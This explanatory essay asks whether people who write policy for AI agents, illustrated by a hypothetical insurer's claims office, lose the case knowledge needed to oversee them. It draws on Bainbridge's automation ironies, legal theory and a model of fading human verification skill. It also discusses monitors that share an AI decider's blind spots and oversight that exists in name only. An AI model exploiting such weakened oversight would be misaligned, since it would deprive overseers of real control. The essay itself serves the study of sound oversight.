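# Loss of case knowledge among people who set policy for AI but no longer decide cases

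## Setting policy without deciding cases

Organisations that hand casework to AI agents (programs that carry out many steps of work on their own) can keep people in charge in two ways. Under *decision-level direction*, a person decides each case or approves the agent's answer before it takes effect. Under *policy-level direction*, people called *policy-setters* write and revise the rules, and the agents decide every case under them. Policy-level direction can keep pace with the agents, but the people best placed to write the rules often learned their trade by deciding cases, which they stop doing once the agents take over. If good rules depend on that experience and the experience fades, the rules will slowly get worse under policy-level direction.

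In a hypothetical insurer's claims office, AI agents decide 200,000 claims a month under a written policy that six people maintain. All six used to decide claims full-time. Now they edit the policy and read a monthly report on the number of claims received, the share paid, the time taken to pay, and the number of claimants who complained. They could not go back to deciding every claim themselves. At ten minutes a claim and 150 working hours a month, one person can decide 900 claims, so six can decide 5,400, or 2.7 per cent of the total.

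At least one insurer, Allianz Partners, has used AI agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes but left the decisions to people, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. Public agencies automated decisions as well, long before language models existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened at the Dutch student-grant office. Its officials once knew their applicants, sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on, and set grants largely by their own judgement. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's answer. After a new law in 1986, form processors replaced them, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged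 a formal objection. From about 1996 the form processors began to disappear too, leaving staff who built and maintained systems and did not handle individual cases.

People who still decide individual cases may also lose case knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents approve so many requests that they stop looking closely at them. They still formally decide each case, but they probably learn very little from it.

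Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in the Dutch office passed to system designers and legal policy staff, who chose what a vague term would mean for everybody at once. The administrative court rejected the software's reading of the travel-expenses scheme. The older arrangement could be unfair too, since a girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. But the designers at least had to define vague terms, because conventional software can't run without definitions. An AI agent reads a policy in ordinary English and supplies a meaning itself, so a policy-setter can leave a word vague without ever noticing.

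### What a case teaches, and how people lose it

A *case* is one matter that needs a decision, such as a single claim. A *hard case* is one that the rule does not clearly settle, or settles in a way that looks wrong. Suppose the policy tells the agents to pay for sudden water damage and refuse gradual water damage. A woman comes home after three weeks away and finds her kitchen floor ruined. A pipe joint under the sink had failed while she was away and dripped until she returned. The damage could count as sudden, because the joint failed in an instant, or as gradual, because the floor rotted over weeks.

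*Case knowledge* is knowing what cases arrive, how the rule's words fit them and what follows from deciding them, together with the skill to decide them. The monthly sheet shows the kitchen floor claim only as one refusal among thousands. An experienced claims handler knows that claims for slow leaks in empty houses arrive together after the summer holidays, so the rule has to cope with them. She notices that "sudden" can describe the joint while "gradual" describes the floor, and that the policy doesn't specify which applies. She knows that after a refusal the claimant often cannot pay to dry the house out, and that the office then tends to receive a bigger claim for mould in spring. She can also decide the claim, because she can tell from the photographs and the plumber's invoice whether the damp is three weeks or three years old.

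People can lose this knowledge, or never have it, in ways that call for different remedies. *Decay* is the fading of knowledge through lack of use, as when a policy-setter who could once date rot from a photograph now guesses. *Staleness* occurs when she remembers what she knew but the cases have changed. She still judges the leaks of five years ago well, but claimants now send photographs that an image generator has touched up. *Non-formation* means the knowledge was never acquired, as with her successor, who came from the data team and has never decided a claim.

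Practice on old files would help with decay but not with staleness, and it might even strengthen habits that suit the old claims. A refresher course is useless to the successor, who needs to be taught from the start by someone still able to teach. *Deskilling*, the usual word for the loss of skill in a person or workforce after a machine takes over the work, covers decay and non-formation but not staleness, since the out-of-date policy-setter would easily pass any test built from old claims. The losses also happen on different timescales. If one of the six original policy-setters leaves each year and no replacement has done casework, then after six years nobody in the office has ever decided a claim, however much the veterans practised. So rotation (set periods back on casework) and parallel decision (deciding a claim the agent has already decided, without seeing its answer) may each help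 more with one of these losses than with another.

Mitchell and colleagues make part of the same distinction for AI agents in general, between experts whose skills atrophy and users who never develop the foundations. Workers have begun to describe both problems in their own work. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One explained that debugging by hand used to mean reading documents and code of no direct use to the problem, but that this reading was how an engineer built up a picture of the system. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer doesn't build that picture. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" said they would have worried more earlier in their career. Anthropic calls the general difficulty a "paradox of supervision"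 because supervising Claude takes the coding skill that heavy use of Claude may wear down.

Some of their colleagues were not worried. One agreed that the skills were atrophying but thought they would come back if needed. Another objected to talk of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will one day go back to how it was. These are self-reports about writing code, which staff gave to their own employer without anonymity. They show that people who delegate to AI notice something like decay and fear that some skills will never form, but they don't show that either problem has damaged anyone's rules.

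### The self-erosion claim

Stated in full, the claim that policy-level direction erodes itself has four links.

1. Good rules need case knowledge.
2. Delegating the cases cuts off the supply of case knowledge.
3. The case knowledge that policy-setters already have fades, goes out of date or fails to reach their successors.
4. Reports and statistics do not replace it.

The conclusion depends on all four links, so a critic can defeat the argument by refuting any one of them. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of being true and the links are independent, the whole claim has about a 41 per cent chance. The links are probably not fully independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly confidence should fall when an argument depends on several plausible steps.

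Policy-setters would not need case knowledge if people who had never decided a claim wrote rules that worked just as well. The cut in supply would be harmless if cases kept reaching policy-setters in some other way. The Dutch student-grant office still received objections, but complaints give a skewed sample, because claimants whom the agents wrongly refuse may write in, while those they wrongly pay almost certainly won't. In the Dutch system for traffic fines, which Bovens and Zouridis also studied, a person first looked at a case when a driver appealed, and drivers seldom did. If the optimistic engineer at Anthropic is right that skill returns when needed, its fading would matter little.

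Whether reports can replace casework is harder to guess. If one claim in 10,000 is of a certain type, there are about twenty of them among 200,000 claims a month. A handler who decides 900 claims a month meets one roughly every eleven months, and may well have forgotten the last by the time the next arrives. A search through the agents' records could find all twenty at once. For rare cases, searching the records can therefore work much better than experience, provided somebody thinks to do it. The six policy-setters will look for slow leaks in empty houses only if it occurs to them that the word "sudden" might give the wrong result there. Casework arguably prompts that suspicion, although an AI system that flagged doubtful readings of the policy might prompt it too.

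The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a version of this worry about industrial automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues restate it for AI agents as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their overseers watch agents work and approve their steps. People who set policy are further from the work and see even fewer cases, so if the effect is real, it should be stronger for them, unless writing rules requires less of the skill being lost.

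On the day the agents start work, the six have years of casework behind them and probably know more about claims than they ever will again. The self-erosion claim predicts that a sound policy will get worse at handling new hard cases over the years. A successful first year is therefore weak evidence against it, and a pilot lasting a few months would provide almost none.

### Directing in name only

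If the claim is right, the loss of case knowledge leads to some badly drafted rules and also weakens the argument for calling policy-level direction *human* direction, since much of that argument rests on the policy-setters. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch an AI system's behaviour across many tasks and change the system to prevent future harm. The six policy-setters do a form of systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues say that people need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it. They warn of an illusion of human control when people carry responsibility but lack the power to prevent harm. The claims office risks the reverse, because its policy-setters can rewrite any line of the policy at any time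 but may not know which line needs rewriting.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact standard in 2018, under which a system is under *meaningful human control* only if it meets two conditions. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Margondai, Rader and colleagues take this standard to require more than the presence of a person in the loop. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) restates the two conditions for AI agents. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Tracing* requires at least one human involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and be in the right position to bear moral responsibility for it.

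Neither condition requires a person to handle each case. A policy-setter can be the human whose reasons the system tracks, and policy-level direction is in principle compatible with meaningful control. The tracing condition is harder to meet. In the original account, the human must understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the effects its use may have, and must also see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. One person must meet all of these requirements, so it is not enough for the engineers to know how the agents behave while the policy-setters accept the blame. A policy-setter who does not know that the word "sudden" is leaving people with wet houses knows too little about the effects, and on a strict reading directs the office in name only.

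That verdict is somewhat open to dispute. A policy-setter who could open any file might count as "in a position to understand" without ever opening one. Tracing also requires only a grasp of capabilities and effects, which is less than the full skill of deciding claims. But the agents' good performance does not vindicate the policy-setter, because they could apply a bad policy flawlessly 200,000 times a month. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes this point about rules for the output of language models: "Successful enforcement cannot validate the purpose it serves."

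How much understanding the job takes depends on what writing a rule involves. Margondai and colleagues observe that people use the word "judgment" for two different things. *Preference-setting* means deciding what to aim for and how much each outcome matters. *Verification competence* is the skill of evaluating what the machine produces. They think that handing work to AI does not obviously erode preference-setting, but their evidence, which they call contested, suggests that verification is the kind of skill that fades without practice. In their account, the human role that survives automation needs both, and a person who lets verification go is left with "a signature on someone else's work".

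Some of what the six do is setting preferences. They can agree that they would rather pay ten doubtful claims than refuse one honest one, and years away from casework need not make them worse at that. Those years may make them worse at turning the preference into a rule that sorts leaks correctly. Whoever drafts the rule has to foresee how its wording will apply to claims that have not yet arrived, and somebody later has to check whether it applied as expected. The office could set only the goals and ask an AI system to draft the rule, but the six would still have to verify that the draft does what they want.

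It isn't obvious that any of the six had a preference about slow leaks in empty houses before the claim for the kitchen floor came in. If people learn what they want from a rule partly by seeing the cases it governs, then they need casework to set preferences too.

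## Whether good rules need experience of cases

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people work out what they want from a rule by meeting the cases it covers. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so have not fully settled their own aim. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its drafters had cars and motorcycles in mind and wanted the park to be quiet. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, they have to weigh, for the first time, a little noise against the child's fun.

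Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*. A general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of cases that people can reasonably dispute. A rule can also be clear and still give a bad result. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), notes that the park rule may keep out a harmless ceremonial vehicle while admitting noisy or dangerous machines that aren't vehicles.

The word "sudden" has the same open texture in the claims office. A burst pipe is in the core of its meaning, and the ruined kitchen floor is in the penumbra. One common reason for excluding gradual damage is that an owner who lives with a drip ought to notice it and call a plumber, but this owner was away. Until her claim came in, nothing had prompted the six policy-setters to ask whether they cared about how long the water ran or about whether anyone could have stopped it.

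Hart's argument supports a modest version of the first link, that rules need correction by cases. It doesn't support the stronger version, that whoever writes a rule must decide cases personally. A park warden could stop the child, and a committee could settle the matter later from the warden's note. If correction is enough, the six can have difficult claims sent up to them and keep writing good rules without deciding any. But if they must decide claims themselves, no reporting arrangement will make up for the loss of casework.

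Even the modest version requires someone to notice that a claim is difficult. Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic, argued that nobody can tell the core of a rule from its penumbra without asking what the rule is for. An agent that takes "gradual" to mean "over several weeks" will see no difficulty in the kitchen floor claim and will refuse it without escalating it.

### Deciding first and finding the rule afterwards

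Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1870 that the merit of the common law, which judges build up through their decisions, is that it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Holmes's judge both decides cases and makes the rules, so of these legal arguments, his comes closest to the stronger claim. The usual defence, as Schauer sets it out, is that a rule-maker can see from a live dispute what a rule would do in practice, but can only speculate without one. American federal courts follow the same idea by refusing to give opinions on legal questions until somebody has a real dispute about them.

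But federal courts have other reasons for refusing to give opinions without a dispute, such as the separation of powers, and Schauer points out that many state courts and foreign constitutional courts do give them. Judges also learn from many cases that they never decided. *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), Sherwin's reply to Schauer, describes how they search earlier opinions for binding rules and factual analogies. Most of what a judge knows about an unusual kind of dispute probably comes from other judges' cases, which favours the modest version.

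In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court considered how much experience a rule-writer needs. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, was reviewing plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought preferred stock that would have given them more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. They did this without fraud or concealment, and the SEC had no rule against it, but it refused to let them profit. In 1943 the Court rejected the SEC's order because the agency had relied on court precedents that didn't support it. The SEC then reached the same result by arguing from its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld the new order.

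The managers' side had argued that the SEC could act only by making a general rule for future cases. The Court answered that an agency may need to decide case by case when it could not have foreseen a problem, when it lacks the experience to turn "its tentative judgment into a hard and fast rule", or when the problem varies too much for any rule to cover. It also held that agencies should make rules in advance "as much as possible".

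*Chenery* therefore supports waiting for cases before fixing a rule, but it does not require the rule's drafter to have decided them. The experience belonged to an agency, whose staff can divide casework and drafting between them. The decision is also about legal authority. Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II “Doctrine”*, report that lawyers commonly take it to let agencies make policy either by issuing rules or by deciding cases, unless a statute prevents them. Some statutes do limit the choice. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency can set pollution standards only by rule, and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission can impose sanctions only by deciding cases.

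Justice Robert Jackson dissented, mocking the majority for relying on the agency's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted" (quoted in the blog post *I Give Up*, 2003). His criticism is partly unfair. The SEC had not dealt with managers who bought stock during a reorganisation, but it had dealt with many reorganisations. It knew that managers draft the plan, can amend it at any time and get early news of what the agency thinks, so it could see how they might use these advantages to buy stock cheaply. An experienced claims handler hopes to do the same with a new type of claim. However, the Court asked only whether the SEC had substantial evidence and legal authority for its order, so the ruling doesn't show that experience led the SEC to a good answer.

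Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the Court's 1943 opinion, agreed in a letter to the Chief Justice that the case would have been totally different if the SEC had "summarized their experience" in a general rule (Frankfurter, 1943). If a rule summarises experience, someone must have had that experience, though the drafter can summarise other people's.

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin worked with the national commission that drew up ethical guidance for American research on human subjects in the 1970s. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they report that its members, who came from different professions and religious backgrounds, largely agreed about what to do in particular kinds of case but disagreed about why. If so, people's judgements about cases can be more reliable than the principles they give for them, and a policy-setter who begins with principles may be starting from the less reliable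 of the two. But the commissioners reached agreement by discussing types of research, without having to run experiments themselves. Jonsen and Toulmin also took part in the commission's work and were defending case-based ethics in the book, so their account is weak evidence about how other committees would behave.

John Rawls gave cases a smaller role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed testing moral principles against *considered judgments*, which people make with confidence, when they are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. When a principle and a judgement conflict, either may be revised. The six could test a claims policy this way without deciding real claims, by imagining a claim, asking what outcome seems right and comparing that with what the policy requires. But they can test the policy only on claims they think of. Rawls's conditions also raise a doubt about judgements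 made while deciding real cases, since a person with a distressed claimant on the telephone may not be calm.

### The pull of the case at hand

Schauer turns that doubt into an objection to the whole common-law method. A rule covers many future cases, so whoever writes it has to guess what they will look like, and the case in front of her distorts the guess. People judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so she takes the present case to be typical. She also starts from it when she imagines other cases, and doesn't move far enough away. Its most striking features determine which features she looks for in the rest.

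Schauer thinks that having to decide the case makes this worse. A judge wants the right result for the people in court, so she is tempted to announce whichever rule produces it most directly, even if that rule will give bad results in later cases. His view implies that rule-writers would do better to look at cases without deciding them, which is a problem for the claim that they should decide cases personally.

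Schauer's examples come mostly from the Supreme Court. In *Kumho Tire* (1999) the justices had to decide when courts should admit expert testimony. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on its design, although the tyre was bald and had been badly repaired several times. Schauer thinks the Court made its rule to deal with bogus experts without knowing how common they were. He concedes that his own examples might be as unrepresentative as the cases he complains about.

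Some experiments support the basic effect. Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) describes a study by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon in which people judged whether a man was liable for an allegedly defamatory post on an internet bulletin board. Evidence of his good or bad character affected their verdicts and also whether they thought a bulletin board was like a newspaper, a general question unrelated to his character. In another study, by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, people set punitive damages for a case of fraud, a case of physical injury, or both. People who saw only one case gave more for the fraud, but those who saw both together gave more for the injury.

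These participants saw one or two cases, whereas a full-time claims handler decides 900 a month. Seeing the fraud and the injury together seems to have corrected a mistake that people made when they saw either alone, so a single claim may be much less likely to mislead someone who has hundreds to compare it with. Rachlinski accepts that single cases distort judgement but calls the overall comparison between courts and legislatures indeterminate. Courts return to a problem with new facts, and they see it from both sides, as when a borrower sues a lender in one case and a lender sues a borrower in the next. They are also good at finding patterns. American judges have sorted the many ways in which a product can injure someone into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn.

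Legislators, who don't decide cases, can also rely too much on a single case. Rachlinski's example is the American law on abandoned hazardous waste, which Congress passed after chemicals were found leaking under a neighbourhood called Love Canal. The law suited Love Canal, where people lived on the site and the waste came from one company that was still solvent. At many other sites, some of the polluters were bankrupt or nobody lived nearby, and the law was expensive and worked badly. Sherwin argues that judges protect themselves from this kind of mistake by consulting precedents, but she admits that neither she nor Schauer has data on how well this works.

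Policy-setters who have given up casework may be more exposed to vivid cases than those who still do it. Suppose that the agents decide 4,000 water-damage claims a month and the policy gives a bad result in 40 of them, or 1 per cent. If 20 of those claimants complain, and the six open only their files, the policy will have failed in every file they read. Schauer warns that a rule which is right 99 per cent of the time may be very good, but that people who see only the other 1 per cent will keep changing it. He also notes that people rarely bother to challenge a bad rule when it is clear. Some claimants will give up when they read that the policy excludes gradual damage, which skews the complaints further.

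Reading a random sample of files would correct much of this without anyone deciding a claim. Schauer's remedy is to delay the rule until the rule-maker has seen many examples, although he thinks the first may still colour the rest. The office could also have policy-setters decide claims and draft policy at different times. A policy-setter who decides fifty claims in spring and revises the policy in summer is under no pressure to write a rule that rescues a particular claimant. The vivid-case objection therefore applies strongly to writing a rule while deciding a case, but much less to having decided cases in the past.

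### Statistical rules against expert judgement

Another objection is that experience isn't worth very much. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies that compared expert judgement with statistical rules, many of them about psychological diagnosis or predictions of behaviour. In virtually all of the studies, the statistical rule did as well as the experts or better, even though the experts had years of practice. Such experts often never learn whether they were right, and they weigh the same evidence differently from one day to the next. A claims handler, for example, rarely hears what happens after she refuses a claim, and she may be harsher on a Friday afternoon.

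This is a good argument for letting agents apply a rule consistently, and to that extent it favours policy-level direction, but it doesn't show that people without experience can write the rule. The studies compare predictions with known outcomes, such as whether a patient had a particular illness. The office could use the same method to predict which refused claims will lead to a mould claim in spring. But no formula can determine whether "sudden" should describe the joint or the floor, because there is no recorded outcome to predict.

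Somebody also has to choose what goes into the formula. Dawes and his colleagues describe a study of Hodgkin's disease in which pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features, then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly. The pathologists combined the evidence poorly, but the formula depended on their knowing what to look for and being able to see it. They examined the slides without deciding anybody's treatment, so the study is better evidence for the value of examining cases than for the value of deciding them.

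Meehl also recognised an exception, now known as the broken-leg case. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The kitchen floor looks like a similar exception, because a fact the rule left out (the owner's absence) changes the answer. Dawes and his colleagues warn that experts who may override a formula find too many exceptions and usually do worse than if they had followed it. Experience may help the six suspect an exception, but they should check the suspicion against many claims before they rewrite the policy.

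### Directing work without practising it

Plenty of people direct work they can't do. The sociologist Harry Collins and the physicist Gary Sanders, who had managed very large scientific projects, tried to explain how in a 2007 article, *They Give You the Keys and Say "Drive It!"*, using two kinds of expertise. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do its work, acquired through long conversation with people who can. *Referred expertise* is experience of one field applied in another. A manager who has built particle detectors but never a telescope still knows how such projects tend to go wrong and when to distrust a confident estimate.

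If the two men are right, the stronger version of the first link is not true of directing work in general. The six might need only to talk fluently about claims, and their successor might manage with experience from elsewhere.

Both kinds of expertise, however, depend on practice, either by other people or by the same person earlier. Interactional expertise comes from talking to practitioners, and if the agents decide every claim, the office will eventually have no human ones. The six's knowledge of claims will then be several years out of date. They could question the agents instead, but an agent that considered only one meaning of "gradual" when it refused a claim will explain the refusal fluently without mentioning the other meaning. Referred expertise helps a successor only if the earlier work was similar in the relevant way. A former plumber would know that joints can fail suddenly.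 The successor from the data team would be good at drawing a fair sample of files, but might not know what to look for in them.

The six policy-setters also have a different job from the head of a telescope project, who chooses between specialists' proposals and can ask another specialist when in doubt. The six write the words that determine each result. That is closer to doing the specialists' work than to managing them, and it probably takes more than being able to talk fluently about it. So Collins and Sanders give the office a reason to think that not all six need to decide cases, provided that some people nearby still do.

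### What a summary of every claim keeps and drops

The fourth link is the claim that reports can't replace case knowledge. That is plausible for the monthly sheet, with its counts and averages. It is much less obvious for an AI system that reads all 200,000 files, summarises each one and groups the results. Besides finding rare claims, such a system could find patterns that no single handler would see. If a dishonest repair firm sends the same invoice in support of thirty claims, and each claim goes to a different handler, no handler has reason to be suspicious. A system that compares all the files could find the duplicates immediately.

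The kitchen floor claim is a harder test. The file contains a claim form, photographs, a plumber's invoice and notes from two phone calls. An accurate summary might read: "Water damage to kitchen floor. Pipe joint failed under sink. Leak lasted about three weeks, house unoccupied. Gradual damage, refused."

| In the file | In the summary | Why it matters to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The plumber writes that the joint snapped cleanly | "Pipe joint failed" | The cause was sudden |
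| The owner left the day before the leak began | "House unoccupied" | She could not have noticed the drip |
| The floor rotted over three weeks | "Gradual damage" | The agent applied the word to the floor and not to the joint |
| The owner asks whether to lift the wet boards, and the office tells her to wait | Nothing | Waiting makes a mould claim more likely |
| She mentions that she can't afford a dehumidifier | Nothing | A refusal now may cost the office more in spring |

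Nothing in the summary is false, and it keeps the cause, the duration and the empty house, which is enough for a search to find similar claims. It omits both telephone calls, and with them most of the decision's consequences. More seriously, the words "gradual damage" look like a fact about the claim, like the three weeks, but they record the agent's choice between two readings of the policy. A policy-setter who reads that the leak lasted for weeks, that the damage was gradual and that the agent refused the claim will probably agree and go on to the next claim.

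The summary's categories also limit what she can notice. If the system recorded only cause, duration, cost and result, the summaries would omit the fact that the house was empty, and no later search of them could recover it. The office can reduce this risk by keeping the original files searchable and letting the system form its own groups. But any grouping depends on how similarity is defined. A system might group claims by room, cause or cost and never group together those in which the owner could not have known about the leak. That group matters only to someone who has asked why the policy excludes gradual damage. An AI system might well ask that, particularly if someone told it to look for claims whose result defeats the rule's purpose.

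Human casework has fixed categories too. Handlers learn the office's claim codes and probably stop noticing whatever the codes leave out. A summary should be compared with a real handler, who has her own habits and won't always do better.

A summariser may also share the blind spots of the agent that decided the claim. If a separate reviewer missed one error in five, it would leave 8 of the 40 water-damage claims that go wrong each month unmentioned. If the summariser were the same model as the decider, and missed nine in ten because it read "gradual" in the same way, it would leave 36 unmentioned. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why the number of files a system reads is a poor guide to how many errors it will find. A summariser built on a different model might help, although two models that learned from similar text may well make similar mistakes. To find out how often they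 do, the office would have to compare them with something else, such as parallel decisions by the policy-setters.

Better instructions would probably help more. The office could ask the system to list every word in the policy that it had to interpret, with the other possible reading and the result under that reading. The entry for the kitchen floor would then show that the refusal depended on the word "gradual" and that the agent would have paid under the other reading. This would give the policy-setter much of what she used to learn from deciding such a claim herself. She would also have to choose a reading, and people who judge examples one after another often revise their standards as they go, which researchers call criteria drift. The most useful summary of a hard claim may therefore be one that leaves the decision to her.

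## Theories of how automation runs down expertise

Even if good rules require case knowledge, directing AI through policy undermines itself only if the people who set policy lose that knowledge. The best-known argument that they would comes from research on factories and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over keeping the process at its targets. Engineers who thought human operators unreliable automated everything they could. The operators still had to check that the computer was working properly, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it wasn't. Bainbridge argued that only people who regularly ran the plant could do either job well.

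### The operator and the policy-setter

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings to either side of the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may handle it like a novice. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. If a reading then looks odd, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment.

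Policy-setters don't operate equipment by hand, so the evidence on physical skill has little bearing on them, but the confusion over feedback may well affect them. Suppose the six tighten the definition of "sudden" and refusals rise by more than they expected. Someone who no longer knows the claims will struggle to tell whether the wording is too strict or the claims have got worse. She may loosen the wording, see payments jump, and tighten it again.

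Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply more directly. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Trainees who are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises understand and remember little of it. She reported some concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were "riding on their skills" from having run the plants by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. In the claims office, staff who stop deciding claims lose knowledge they once had, and later staff never acquire it.

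But claims handlers seldom find out whether a decision was right, whereas plant operators often knew within seconds whether an action had worked. So handlers may never have had as much case knowledge as they thought, or they may have got it in other ways, such as arguing with colleagues over a file. Either way, the six may have less to lose than Bainbridge's operators had.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automatic systems well. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Strauch, in a 2017 article also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected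 its failures better than people who watched an automatic controller. The half-hour limit doesn't apply to the six, who don't have to stare at a screen. But the monthly sheet resembles the operator's log, and a policy-setter could approve it for years without taking it in. Bainbridge also speculated that operators might not learn much from displays so clear that they never had to think about them. If so, readers might remember less from a very good summary of the month's claims than from a mediocre one.

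Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody notices a trend until it is too late to control. An AI agent could hide a badly worded policy in the same way. If the agents happened to apply "gradual" generously and paid for leaks in empty houses, the six would not learn that their wording was poor. The problem would appear only when the insurer switched to a new model that applied the word more strictly, and it would look like a fault in the model.

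In the hardest of Bainbridge's ironies, the operator must monitor a computer that weighs more factors than he can, and faster. He can't check each decision as the computer makes it, so he can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable". But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, then his judgement isn't good enough to check it, and Bainbridge called his task impossible.

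That is too strong for the claims office, at least at first. An insurer may bring in agents because they are fast and cheap, while a good handler can still decide any single claim and can spend an hour on it if she likes. But once a policy-setter has lost her case knowledge, she can compare the agents' decisions only with the policy, which is what she is supposed to be testing. Refusing to pay for the kitchen floor complies with the policy, so it would look acceptable to her.

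Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get practice from handling alarms and these systems raise few. Suppose the agents refer one claim in 500 to the six, who then see 400 claims a month, or about 67 each. That is a fair amount of practice. If better agents and a better policy cut referrals to one in 50,000, the six see four claims a month between them. Bainbridge suggested that operators might run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator, though she admitted that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

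The analogy fails most clearly on time pressure. Bainbridge's operator may have minutes or seconds, and she ended her paper by observing that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A policy-setter who finds a bad rule can take two weeks to fix it. She can pull fifty files, phone a plumber, ask a retired handler, and tell the agents to stop refusing claims of that kind until she has finished. She never has to take over the 200,000 claims herself. She therefore avoids much of what makes the operator's position hopeless, and might still repair a rule well even if her skills are rusty.

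But a failing plant usually gives some sign, such as rising pressure or a siren. When the agents apply a bad rule correctly, no instrument registers a fault, because every refusal is what the policy requires. The policy-setter's extra time is useful only after she has noticed a problem, and noticing it may be what she most needs case knowledge for. So in her case, Bainbridge's argument applies more to faults she never looks for than to slow or clumsy repairs.

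Bainbridge's account is also largely an argument. She had studies of manual skill and of attention to draw on, but she could report only a concern about the loss of skill between generations. Strauch, who had retired from the American agency that investigates transport accidents, counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by late 2016 and judged the problems still unresolved. The citations show that many researchers found the ironies worth studying, but they don't measure how much skill declines.

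### Why a sensible organisation would let skill go

Bainbridge explains how operators lose their skill, but a sensible employer could foresee the loss and pay to prevent it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a reason why it might choose not to. Li Gan is an economist, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They model an organisation that uses an automatic checker and human reviewers to catch errors in its work. The checker usually works but sometimes fails, and the reviewers' skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training.

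While an automated checker works, it and the human reviewer both provide evidence about whether an item contains an error. A better checker catches most errors alone, so a skilled reviewer adds less. Her practice still costs the organisation the same, and at some point it is no longer worth the money. The organisation then cuts back on practice, so when the checker fails, the reviewers are worse than they would have been if they had worked with a poor checker.

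In the numerical illustration, the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound items, and the share of errors it finds is

Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645)

The three terms under the root are amounts of evidence. Someone with no special training contributes 0.25, skill adds to that, and the checker adds more while it works. The threshold of 1.645 holds false alarms to 5 per cent, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

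If reviewers have a skill of 0.48 and work with a weak checker, with a strength of 2.25, the organisation finds 53.2 per cent of errors. Training that adds one unit of reviewer skill would raise that by 10.5 percentage points, to 63.7 per cent. With a strong checker, with a strength of 16, the organisation already finds 99.3 per cent of errors, and the same training, at the same cost, would add only 0.2 points, for a total of 99.5 per cent.

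Gan and Gan then calculate how much skill each organisation would keep if it minimised the long-run total cost of errors, practice and training. In the table, each organisation starts after a long period in which the checker has worked.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
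| Weak | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Without the machine's help, people find 75.0 per cent of errors in the organisation with the weak checker and 21.5 per cent in the one with the strong checker (*unaided detection*). People with no special training would find 12.6 per cent. Most of the gap closes within ten periods, because the organisation starts to retrain as soon as the checker fails.

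These outcomes are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the costs and rates of loss to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real workplace. They say the decline in unaided detection during colonoscopy is consistent with the mechanism, but accept that such evidence doesn't isolate the cause.

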